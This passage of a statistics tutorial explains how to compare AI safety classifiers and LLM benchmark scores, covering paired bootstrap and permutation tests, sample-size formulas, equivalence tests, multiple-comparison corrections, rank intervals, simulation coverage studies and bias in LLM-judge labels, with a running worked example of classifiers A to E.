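The test also assumes independent cases. If B classifies cases from one template correctly and A does not, the test may count a dozen disagreements in B's favor that all reflect the same difference. Miller adapts clustered standard errors to this problem by applying them to the case-by-case differences instead of to each model's scores. The standard error then depends on how correlated the differences are within a template. This correlation may be smaller than the correlation between scores, because a template that is hard for both classifiers adds nothing to the difference.

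### Testing a difference in F1

McNemar's test works for recall, the false-alarm rate and accuracy, but not for F1, because F1 is not a share of a fixed set of cases. A test of F1 also needs the paired results on the safe cases. Suppose A and B both raise false alarms on 21 safe cases, A alone on another 14 and B alone on another 17, which matches their totals of 35 and 38.

The paired bootstrap resamples the test set as for a single score, but keeps both classifiers' verdicts attached to each case and records the difference between their F1 scores on each draw. B leads by 1.3 F1 points. The delta method, applied to the paired results, gives this lead a standard error of 1.4 points, so the bootstrap interval should run from about −1.4 to 3.9 points.

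Drawing a separate sample for each classifier would lose the benefit of pairing and raise the standard error to 2.1 points. Wang shows the effect with two training runs of a coding model, tested on 500 software tasks. Separate resampling made one run's lead look like noise. Paired resampling put the lead at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five successive versions of the model raised it to 3.5.

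If cases come in groups, the program should draw whole groups. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, a study of language models that judge the conduct of AI agents. They kept all the verdicts on an item together in each of 10,000 draws.

The permutation test, also called the randomization test, gives a p-value for the difference in F1. For each case, the program swaps the two classifiers' verdicts with probability one half. It then computes the difference in F1, and repeats all of this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. For A and B it is about 0.35. Swapping identical verdicts changes nothing, so only swaps in the 33 unsafe and 31 safe cases where the verdicts differ affect the result. Applied to recall instead of F1, the test gives the same p-value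 as the exact McNemar test, apart from a small error due to the limited number of repetitions.

The permutation test assumes that the classifiers' verdicts are interchangeable, which is a stronger condition than having equal F1 scores. Two classifiers could both reach an F1 of 87%, one through high recall and the other through high precision, without their verdicts being interchangeable. The bootstrap interval estimates the difference in F1 and doesn't need that assumption.

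### How many cases a paired comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%.

If two classifiers are equally good, their observed difference has a standard error of √(D/n). The test therefore reports a significant result when the difference exceeds 1.96√(D/n). If the true difference is δ, the observed difference varies around δ with a standard error of √((D − δ²)/n). A normally distributed quantity is above a threshold 80% of the time if its average lies 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. The test therefore has 80% power when:

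δ = 1.96√(D/n) + 0.84√((D − δ²)/n)

Solving for n gives the number of cases:

n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − δ²))²/δ²

When δ is small, the required number of cases is about 7.85 × D/δ². It grows in proportion to the disagreement rate D and quadruples when the gap δ halves.

| True gap | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 630 |
| 3 points | 430 | 870 | 1,740 |
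| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 |

The first figure in the table is an extreme case, because if two classifiers disagree on 5% of cases and their scores differ by five points, the same classifier must be right every time they disagree. The figures are numbers of unsafe cases for recall, safe cases for false-alarm rates, and both for accuracy.

If the two classifiers were tested on separate samples, telling a score of 85% from one of 87% would take about 4,700 cases for each, or 9,400 in total. A shared set needs 1,960 if the classifiers disagree on 10% of cases. The quick formula in the planning software *evalci* is for proportions from separate samples, though its simulation option allows for correlation between the two models' results.

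A developer who expected a three-point gap and 11% disagreement, as with A and B, would need about 960 unsafe cases. Miller gets almost the same number, 969 questions, for a three-point gap under similar assumptions. If unsafe cases were as common as toxic prompts are in ToxicChat, the developer would have to label roughly 13,500 prompts to collect 960. A test with 300 unsafe cases would detect the gap about 35% of the time.

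The formula also gives the smallest gap that an existing test set can reliably detect. With 10% disagreement and 80% power, that gap in recall is 3.2 points on WildGuardTest's 754 harmful prompts, 3.9 on OpenAI's 2022 set, 4.6 on ToxicChat, 6.2 on XSTest and 8.8 on SimpleSafetyTests.

If a classifier's verdicts vary randomly between runs, running it several times on each case can reduce the number of cases needed. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

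### Estimating the disagreement rate

The formula requires an estimate of the disagreement rate before the test is run. The best source is a pilot study, and running both classifiers on a development set is usually enough. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, checked this approach on 144 systems submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. The rate at which two systems agreed on the development data had a correlation above 0.99 with their agreement rate on the test data.

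Without a pilot, past results can give a rough estimate of how often two classifiers will disagree. Card and colleagues fitted a regression to the predictions of ten strong language models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. When two models' accuracy differs by two points, the regression predicts disagreement on about 10% of cases if the weaker model's accuracy is 85%, and on about 4% if it is 95%. Safety classifiers trained on different data and for different policies may well disagree more often, which would raise the number of cases needed.

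Card and colleagues also used the regression to judge published research. They collected 57 claims of a new best result on GLUE from 14 papers, most of which reported no significance test. They estimated that only 46% of these comparisons had 80% power, and that about 51% of the claimed improvements would have been significant. They predicted these figures because they didn't have the case-by-case results for most of the claims.

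The problem was worst on the smaller test sets. MRPC, a GLUE test on recognizing paraphrases, has 1,725 cases, about as many as WildGuardTest. An improvement over the best system of the time had to be at least 1.6 points to be reliably detectable on MRPC, but the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points. On QNLI, which has 5,463 cases, the average claimed improvement was 1.3 points, and the smallest reliably detectable one was about 0.6.

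Low power also makes significant results overstate the gap between classifiers. Card and colleagues simulated a two-point gap between classifiers that disagreed on 10% of cases. A test set of 500 cases detected the gap about a quarter of the time. With so few cases, only samples that happened to exaggerate the gap reached significance, and they overstated it by a factor of 1.9 on average, showing almost four points instead of two. With 2,000 cases, power was nearly 80% and the factor fell to 1.1.

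They advise researchers to calculate power before running a comparison. Calculating it afterwards from the observed gap adds nothing, because the result is only the p-value in another form. They also ask leaderboard owners to publish every system's predictions on development data, so that others can estimate disagreement rates.

### Showing that two classifiers are equally good

A non-significant result doesn't show that two classifiers perform equally well, because almost any two would show no significant difference on a small enough test set. If such a result were accepted as evidence of equality, a developer who wanted to claim that a cheaper classifier was as good as an expensive one would benefit from testing on as few cases as possible.

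*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* illustrates the problem. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a system that detects mental-health chatbot users at risk of harming themselves or others. They found no significant difference in its performance between short, medium and long conversations, and so reported that performance did not deteriorate in longer ones. They also acknowledged that the group of longest conversations, which contained 47, was too small for firm conclusions. Recall was 89% in both the shortest and the longest conversations, but the interval for the longest was 75% to 94%, so a fall of ten points would fit the data.

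An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the classifiers differ by more than a chosen margin and requiring evidence that they don't. The margin is the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and the evaluator must choose it before seeing the results. The evaluator then computes a 90% interval for the paired difference, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the classifiers are equivalent to within that margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

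The false-alarm rates of A and B differ by 0.4 points, with a 90% interval of −0.9 to 1.7, so they are equivalent within a margin of two points. That margin is generous, because adding two points to a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean wrongly blocking 40% more users. With a margin of one point, the test would not show equivalence.

The 90% interval for B's lead in recall runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points. This doesn't show that the two classifiers are equivalent, because B could be much better. A company replacing A with B cares only whether B is worse, so it can use a non-inferiority test, which looks only at the lower end of the interval. That end, −0.1, is well above the margin of −2. The data therefore support the claim that B's recall is at most two points lower than A's, but they don't establish that it is higher.

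Non-inferiority and equivalence tests need about as many cases as an ordinary comparison. Suppose two classifiers have the same true recall and disagree on 10% of unsafe cases. With a two-point margin and 80% power, a non-inferiority test needs about 1,550 unsafe cases and an equivalence test needs about 2,140. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers.

The simple interval is unreliable when the classifiers rarely disagree. If two classifiers never disagreed on 50 cases, the interval would have zero width and they would pass with any margin. The Wald interval has the same fault for a perfect score. Better formulas exist. NCSS's *Two Correlated Proportions (McNemar Test)*, a software manual, gives four methods for the difference between paired proportions.

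### Labelling only the differing verdicts

Two classifiers can be compared with far fewer labels than a full test set requires, because only their disagreements matter. Suppose A and B both classify a batch of unlabelled prompts. If they give the same verdict on a prompt, they are both right or both wrong, so that prompt adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. People therefore need to label only the prompts on which A and B disagree, to determine which of the two is right.

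In the running example, A and B give different verdicts on 64 of the 1,000 cases. Annotators who labelled only those 64 would find that B is right on 35 (21 unsafe prompts that it caught and 14 safe ones that it let through) and A on 29. B's accuracy is therefore higher by 6/1,000, or 0.6 percentage points, the same difference that they would find by labelling all 1,000 cases. McNemar's test uses only the counts 35 and 29, and its chi-squared form gives a p-value of 0.45.

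Only the prompts on which the classifiers disagree need labels, so the share that needs labeling is smallest when they rarely disagree. Detecting a one-point gap in accuracy takes 7,850 prompts and about 785 labels at 10% disagreement, and 3,920 prompts and about 196 labels at 5%.

The same 64 labels are enough to test whether the recalls differ, because they show the 21 to 12 split among unsafe cases. Calculating the difference in points also requires the total number of unsafe cases, including those that both classifiers missed. Also labelling the 264 prompts that both classifiers flagged would give the ratio of the two recalls. B caught 264 unsafe prompts and A caught 255, so B's recall is 3.5% higher in relative terms, however many unsafe prompts the batch contains. Estimating either classifier's recall or F1 still requires labels for at least a random sample of the prompts that both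 let through.

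## Ranking many classifiers at once

Ranking k classifiers involves comparing k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so ten classifiers make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Each comparison is another chance of a false finding, meaning a statistically significant difference between two classifiers that are equally good.

If all the classifiers are equally good and the tests are independent, each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of producing no false finding. The chance that 45 tests all produce none is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%, so the chance of at least one false finding is about 90%.

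Real comparisons are not independent, because the tests of A against B and A against C both use A's results. A test set that happens to suit A can therefore produce several false findings at once. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairs showed a significant difference in 19% of the simulations, compared with 26% for independent tests.

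For larger groups, the chance can be calculated from the distribution of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, if every pair of classifiers is equally correlated.

| Classifiers | Pairs | Chance of a false finding, independent tests | Chance of a false finding, shared test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 10 | 45 | 90% | 63% |
| 20 | 190 | over 99.9% | 92% |

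Ten equally good classifiers produce an average of 2.25 false findings (45 pairs × 0.05), with or without correlation. Correlation concentrates these findings in fewer test sets.

### Correcting a list of p-values

Corrections for multiple comparisons control one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a set of comparisons (the "family"). The false discovery rate is the average share of findings that are false, counted as zero when there are no findings. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% allows some false findings, as long as their share averages no more than 5%.

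Suppose we test three more classifiers on the same 300 unsafe cases as A and B. C catches 92% of them, B 88%, A 85%, D 82% and E 75%. The table lists the ten pairs in order of p-value, calculated with the chi-squared form of McNemar's test. The split shows how many cases only the first classifier in each pair caught and how many only the second caught.

| Pair | Split | p-value | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
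|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and E | 56 to 5 | under 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| B and E | 48 to 9 | under 0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| C and D | 39 to 9 | under 0.0001 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| A and E | 40 to 10 | under 0.0001 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| C and A | 30 to 9 | 0.0008 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| D and E | 38 to 17 | 0.0046 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| B and D | 30 to 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| C and B | 19 to 7 | 0.0186 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
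| A and D | 15 to 6 | 0.0495 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| B and A | 21 to 12 | 0.1172 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, nine pairs differ significantly. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% cutoff by the number of comparisons, here ten, which lowers the cutoff for each pair to 0.5% and leaves six significant differences. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances.

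Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate under any correlation, and it never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the last pair to pass is B and D, which makes seven findings. The method can also give corrected p-values. It multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next by nine, and so on down to one for the largest, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match.

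The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It compares the p-value in position i with a threshold of i × 5%/10, finds the last p-value at or below its threshold, and counts every pair up to that position as a finding. The pair C and B passes with a p-value of 0.0186, so there are eight findings. The standard proof assumes that the tests are independent or positively correlated, which is not quite true of all the pairs on a leaderboard.

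Romano-Wolf is one of eleven strategies that *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares in simulations. It controls the family-wise error rate but estimates the correlation between tests from the data, using the paired bootstrap on all the classifiers at once. On each draw, the program measures in standard errors how far each pair's difference has shifted from its observed value, and records the largest shift. The cutoff is the value that the largest shift exceeds in only 5% of draws. The program accepts the pairs whose observed differences, also in standard errors, are above the cutoff, then repeats the calculation on the remaining pairs until no more pass.

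The benefit depends on how strongly the tests are correlated. For ten equally correlated classifiers, the first cutoff is about 3.16 standard errors, compared with 3.26 for Bonferroni, which saves only about 5% of the test cases. The saving is larger when many entries are near-copies, such as one classifier at several thresholds, because their tests against another classifier give nearly the same result.

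On real data, the differences that lose significance after correction for multiple comparisons are mostly between neighbours in the ranking. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which tests language models on accounting tasks, applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to 36 pairs of models. All but two pairs remain significantly different, and both exceptions are pairs of neighbours. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 questions, and their accuracies spanned only 5.3 points. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction.

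### The price in test cases

A stricter cutoff requires more cases. For a single comparison with 80% power, the number of cases is proportional to (1.96 + 0.84)². A Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs replaces 1.96 with 3.26, which multiplies the number of cases by about 2.1. For 190 pairs, the factor is about 2.6. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a factor of 2.11 for 40 pairs, similar to the one for 45.

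Ranking ten classifiers means comparing 45 pairs, and correcting for that many comparisons increases the number of test cases needed. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of unsafe cases, detecting a two-point gap in their recall takes 1,960 unsafe cases when they are the only pair and about 4,200 when they are one of 45. On WildGuardTest's 754 harmful prompts, the same correction raises the smallest reliably detectable gap from 3.2 points to 4.7.

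### Which comparisons a claim needs

Many claims about a ranking don't involve every pair. A company that already uses A may only want to know which of the others are better or worse than A. That takes four comparisons with five classifiers, or nine with ten. Correcting for nine comparisons multiplies the required cases by about 1.7, instead of 2.1 for all 45 pairs. In the example, C is significantly better than A after correction, but B is not.

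To show that C is the best of the five, the evaluator has to show that it beats each of the other four, so the claim depends on the weakest of those results, the p-value of 0.019 against B. No correction is necessary if the evaluator named C before seeing any scores. The evaluator would wrongly call C the best only if C beat a rival that is at least as good, which happens by luck at most 5% of the time.

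Usually, however, the evaluator picks the winner after seeing the results. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, prove that an ordinary two-tailed test between the winner and the runner-up is still enough to confirm the winner in many settings, including opinion polls and treatments tested on separate groups of equal size. The proof relies on a symmetry that can fail when classifiers are tested on the same cases, because a classifier may share many errors with one rival and few with another.

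The shortcut can fail badly when its conditions don't hold. In *Gaussian Rank Verification*, Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025) give an example with five quantities, the best of which is measured far less precisely than the rest. If it scores low, two precisely measured quantities take the top places, and the test confirms the wrong winner at least 34% of the time. A leaderboard could resemble this example if one classifier had been scored on far fewer cases than the others.

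A cruder rule works regardless of which errors the classifiers share. With five classifiers, the winner must beat each of the other four in a one-sided test at 5%/4, or 1.25%. A wrong winner would have to beat the classifier that is actually best. Each of the other four has at most a 1.25% chance of doing that, so the chance of naming the wrong winner is at most 5%. C's one-sided p-value against B is 0.009, so C just qualifies as the best, even though Holm's method over all ten pairs could not separate it from B.

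To show that the whole order is right, we need to test only neighbouring pairs, but every difference must be significant. In the example, the difference between B and A is not. This approach doesn't need a stricter cutoff, but it reduces power. If each of nine neighbouring pairs had an 80% chance of reaching significance, and the tests were independent, all nine would do so only 13% of the time. Kotawala examined the top ten language models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Even without correction, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were too small for a test of that size to detect with 80% power.

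Hung and Fithian also describe a compromise that tests neighbours in the ranking from the top down and stops at the first failure. In a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, this confirms the first four places and stops at fifth, where two candidates were tied. The procedure needs no further correction under the same conditions as their test of the winner.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

A confidence interval for a rank is the range of positions compatible with the data. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) construct this interval by counting significant differences. For example, if two of five classifiers are significantly better than D and one is significantly worse, D can be third at best and fourth at worst, so its interval is 3 to 4.

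The table applies this to the five classifiers, using the seven differences that survive Holm's correction over all pairs.

| Classifier | Significantly better rivals | Significantly worse rivals | Rank interval | Not separable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | none | A, D, E | 1 to 2 | B |
| B | none | D, E | 1 to 3 | C, A |
| A | C | E | 2 to 4 | B, D |
| D | C, B | E | 3 to 4 | A |
| E | C, B, A, D | none | 5 | none |

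With 95% confidence, all five intervals are right at once. They would also be wrong if a test found a difference in the wrong direction, so Mogstad and colleagues test each direction separately. This gives 20 one-sided tests here, and the same seven differences are still significant under Holm's method.

For someone interested in a single classifier, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) applies Holm's method only to the comparisons that involve that classifier, at 2.5% in each direction. C's interval then narrows to first place alone, while the other four stay the same. Each interval is right 95% of the time, but the chance that all of them are right at once can be lower, so they are unsuitable for scanning a leaderboard and picking out the most impressive one.

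Mogstad and colleagues show that ranking classifiers on bootstrap samples of the test set and reporting the range of ranks fails when more than two classifiers are tied or nearly tied. Bootstrap samples carry over the chance gaps between classifiers in the original test set, so they reproduce the observed order too often. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time. The R package *csranks* (2024) implements the method of Mogstad and colleagues.

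In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) keep the bootstrap but draw fewer cases, so that sampling noise outweighs the gaps that arose by chance. For 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, they drew 268 tasks at a time. The two leaders, tied at 79.2%, each came first in about 30% of the draws. Thirteen entries share the top band, and the top band holds more than one model in 12 of the 14 benchmarks they examined.

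The top score also tends to be inflated, because the winner was probably lucky. Xu and colleagues estimate this inflation at 0.9 points for the two leaders. During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

Bands of tied models are easy to read but can misrepresent the evidence. Xu and colleagues go down the ranking and add models to a band as long as all their rank intervals share a position. In the table above, this rule puts C, B and A in one band because all three could be second, even though C is significantly better than A. It also puts A and D in different bands, although the data can't separate them. Overlapping groups would be more accurate: C with B, B with A, A with D, and E alone.

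On a very large test set, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, suggest counting a difference only if it is significantly larger than a chosen margin, such as two points. They also show that rank intervals depend on what the test cases are taken to represent. They compared 15 language models on questions from 57 subjects. The ranks looked certain when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but several rank intervals overlapped when they treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects.

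### An interval and a p-value that disagree

In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested their classifier JudiAct, which reads text and images and chooses whether to allow, warn, ask for verification or refuse. They placed it after a model that answers users and scored the answers users would receive on nine public benchmarks. JudiAct averaged 78.35%, 0.81 points more than GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, the strongest rival in that position. The evidence for this lead is borderline, because the 95% interval (0.14 to 1.60 points) excludes zero but the Holm-corrected p-value (0.0533) is not significant at the 5% level.

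The correction probably doesn't explain this, though it normally would because the interval covers one comparison and the corrected p-value allows for several. He and colleagues don't state which comparisons they corrected together, but they seem to have treated each table as its own family. The 16 comparisons in another table each have an uncorrected p-value of 0.0001 and a corrected one of 0.0016, exactly 16 times as large. The result here is in a table of four comparisons, with corrected p-values of 0.0004, 0.0004, 0.0008 and 0.0533. Holm's method multiplies the largest p-value in a family by one, so 0.0533 would also be the uncorrected value.

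The interval and the p-value then disagree because the interval comes from a bootstrap and the p-value from a permutation test, which assumes that the two classifiers' results are interchangeable. The results are far from interchangeable on individual benchmarks. JudiAct trails by 20 points on VLSBench, a set of risky image questions, and leads by 21 on MM-SafetyBench++, which also rewards helpful answers to safe requests. The permutation test randomly swaps the two classifiers' results, which turns these large, opposite differences into extra noise. The bootstrap, which He and colleagues ran within each benchmark, does not add this noise. That probably explains at least part of the disagreement.

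Both results are close to the threshold, and neither method is wrong. The evidence for an overall lead is weak, and averaging hides much larger differences that would matter more to a buyer.

### Whether to correct at all

The main argument against routine correction is that it hides real differences. C caught 19 unsafe cases that B missed, and B caught 7 that C missed. This difference would be statistically significant in a paper about C and B alone, but it is not significant under Holm's method when A, D and E are in the same table, even though the evidence about C and B is the same. For a buyer choosing between C and B, wrongly treating them as equal could be a worse mistake than wrongly concluding that they differ.

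The choice of family is also partly arbitrary. It could be one table, a whole paper or every paper that uses the same test set, and authors can make their results look stronger by splitting a table or leaving out rival classifiers. Adding a very poor sixth classifier to the example would lower the Bonferroni cutoff from 0.005 to 0.0033, and D and E would no longer differ significantly. Holm's method is less vulnerable to this because it would first accept the five new differences, which are easy to detect, and then treat the original ten pairs as before.

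The argument for correcting for multiple comparisons is that a ranking contains many claims, and readers notice the most striking ones. *evalci* highlights only the eight neighbouring pairs among nine language models but corrects across all 36 pairs, on the grounds that unreported comparisons also count. Even with 14,042 test questions, three of the eight pairs remain unseparated. To limit arbitrary choices, Kotawala declares in advance whether the correction covers all pairs or only neighbouring ranks.

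The reply is convincing for leaderboards, where nobody chose the interesting pair beforehand. It is not very convincing for a company that named two candidates before testing them, and such a company can use the ordinary paired test. A developer who picks the best of many tuned variants of one classifier does need to correct for multiple comparisons, and the correction should count the discarded variants too.

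## Simulation studies of the statistical methods

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of samples. Nobody can check this on a real test set, because the classifier's true recall is unknown. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true value, draws many random test sets and computes an interval from each. The share of intervals that contain the chosen value is called the coverage. Suppose a researcher sets recall at 86% and draws 10,000 test sets of 300 unsafe cases each. If 9,100 of the intervals contain 86%, coverage is 91% and the intervals are too narrow. To check a significance test, the researcher simulates two equally good classifiers and counts how often the test finds a significant difference.

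*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) has a typical set-up, with true rates from 10% to 90%, 2,000 cases per sample and 1,000 repetitions per setting. More repetitions make the coverage estimate more precise. If true coverage is 95%, the estimate has a margin of error of 1.4 points with 1,000 repetitions and 2.5 points with 300. Most studies also report the width of the intervals, because an interval from 0% to 100% would always contain the true rate but be useless.

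### The normal approximation on small test sets

Bowyer and colleagues argue against intervals based on the normal approximation for test sets with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their basic experiment, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100% and generated 200 test sets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases). At 100 cases, the 95% Wald intervals, which use the normal approximation, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage at every size.

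The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, an assumption about which accuracies are plausible before testing. This one treats all accuracies as equally likely. After x successes in n cases, the updated distribution is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), and the interval is its middle 95%. Classifier A identified 255 of 300 unsafe cases, which gives an interval of 80.5% to 88.6%, the same as the Wilson interval to a tenth of a percentage point.

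The basic experiment favours the Bayesian method, because the simulated accuracies exactly follow the method's prior distribution. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with accuracies clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on the smallest test sets, but the problem shrank quickly as the number of cases grew.

In the simulation of clustered cases, each group had its own accuracy, scattered around the model's overall accuracy. On small sets, intervals based on clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, fell short of nominal coverage. Only a Bayesian interval that models the clusters reached it at every size. Two features of the experiment weaken this result. The settings imply an average correlation within groups of about 0.6, roughly twice the 0.28 that Miller's figures imply for a multilingual mathematics test. The Bayesian method also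 assumed the same model of clustering that generated the data, and the follow-up runs varied the overall accuracies but not that model.

In the paired experiment, two models answered the same questions, and their results were usually positively correlated. On small question sets, every non-Bayesian interval for the difference had coverage well below the nominal level. In further runs, the gap between the models' accuracies was fixed at zero, three or eight points. With no gap, the Bayesian interval and the ordinary paired interval had very similar coverage, but the Bayesian interval maintained its coverage better as the gap grew.

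Bootstrap intervals for F1 were also too narrow, while the coverage of Bayesian intervals was again close to nominal. The Bayesian calculation adds 1 to each of the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives), draws thousands of plausible sets of true proportions and computes F1 for each. For classifier A, this gives an interval of 83.1% to 89.0%, within 0.1 points of the converted Wilson interval at both ends.

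Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score, and Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons, clustered cases and F1. They deliberately don't give a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe, because that size depends on the data.

### Methods for 15 to 100 cases

Ian Arawjo tested many more methods in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (September 2026). His simulations cover right-or-wrong results, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5, mostly with 15 to 100 cases. For right-or-wrong results he used 12 true rates from 2% to 98%. He ran each setting 2,000 times for single scores, 300 times for paired comparisons and 500 times for corrections across many comparisons. He also drew random subsets from real language models' results on large benchmarks and treated the score on the whole benchmark as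 the true value.

The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for right-or-wrong results.

| Interval | 15 cases, simulated | 100 cases, simulated | 15 cases, real subsets | 100 cases, real subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score: Wald | 69.1% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 94.9% |
| Single score: bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| Single score: Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
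| Paired difference: bootstrap | 62.9% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| Paired difference: Bayesian | 98.6% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| Paired difference: Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single score, the Bonett-Price interval for a paired difference, and the mid-p version of McNemar's test for a p-value. The Bonett-Price interval adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction and applies the ordinary paired formula to the resulting n + 2 cases. For B's lead over A in recall, it runs from −0.8 to 6.8 points, compared with −0.7 to 6.7 for the ordinary formula. The adjustment matters most when disagreements are rare. With no disagreements in 50 cases, the Bonett-Price interval runs from −5.3 to 5.3 points, while the ordinary interval has zero width.

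The mid-p test found a difference between equally good systems 1.9% of the time, and the exact test did so 1.0% of the time. Both tests are conservative, but the mid-p test detected 33% of the real differences, compared with 28% for the exact test. The simulated differences were large for a leaderboard, corresponding to roughly 6 and 12 percentage points for a system that is right about 90% of the time.

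Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 cases. On simulated paired results, none of the bootstrap variants reached 95% coverage even at 100 cases, and the best reached 91.5%. But on subsets of real benchmarks, the ordinary bootstrap reached 95.5% at that size. Much of the difference is probably because the simulated data deliberately include extreme pairs, such as one where a single system wins every disagreement. The warning is therefore best supported for very small sets, where the bootstrap failed on both kinds of data.

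The two studies reach the same conclusions about Wilson intervals and the weakness of the bootstrap, but different ones about paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues recommend their Bayesian method, but did not compare it with the Bonett-Price interval. Arawjo compared the two and prefers Bonett-Price because its lowest coverage in any setting was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method. Each of these minimums comes from only 300 runs and has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so they are weak evidence that Bonett-Price is better.

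The Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 cases, according to Arawjo. The likely cause is how it computes its interval. It draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights each by how well it fits the results. With more cases, fewer candidates fit, so the interval depends on only a few of them. More draws or a better sampling method should help, but the published version is a poor choice for a comparison on 300 unsafe cases.

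Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf correction for multiple comparisons with 30 or more cases, and prefers Shaffer's procedure with fewer. Shaffer's procedure refines Holm's method by using logical links between comparisons (if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C). The choice of correction makes little difference for right-or-wrong results, where Romano-Wolf and Shaffer each separated the best system from all its rivals 22.8% of the time, compared with 21.9% for Holm's method and 21.0% for Bonferroni.

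His software package, evalstats, applies these choices automatically. In one demonstration, a small language model sorted 120 support tickets into categories using each of eight prompts. The prompt that scored highest on 20 randomly chosen tickets was worse than the best prompt in 43% of draws. Corrected Bonett-Price intervals for all 28 pairs of prompts ruled out the worst prompt in 3% of draws of 20 tickets and 97% of draws of 80.

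### When a language model supplies the labels

Human labels are expensive, so some evaluators use a language model (an LLM judge) to decide whether an answer or a verdict is right. They usually check the judge against a small human-labelled sample, report high agreement and then run ordinary statistical tests on the judge's labels. Arawjo's simulations show that high agreement does not prevent false findings.

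A judge that agrees with humans on 97% of prompts can still make one of two equally good classifiers look significantly better. Suppose classifiers A and B disagree on 500 of 5,000 prompts, and each is right on 250. The judge mislabels 50 of the prompts that A got right and 25 of the prompts that B got right. By the judge's labels, B is right on 275 of the 500 and A on 225, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.025. If the judge also mislabels 75 of the other 4,500 prompts, it still agrees with humans on 97% of the whole set.

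A larger test set makes this worse. With 20,000 prompts and the same error rates, the p-value would be below 0.0001. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives a related limit, in which only more judges, not more test items, reduce the error from a judge's preference for particular systems.

In Arawjo's simulations of ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because a noisier judge's random errors hide its bias, while a consistent judge's bias is easier for the test to detect. For right-or-wrong labels, higher agreement lowered the risk, but a judge with a kappa (chance-corrected agreement) of 0.81 could still produce false findings about 37% of the time when its bias was large.

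He also found the problem in real data. Six language models rated 860 student essays on four topics, and their average ratings agreed with human ratings on a sample with a kappa of 0.66. The models' ratings differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Trained raters had also scored every essay, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47).

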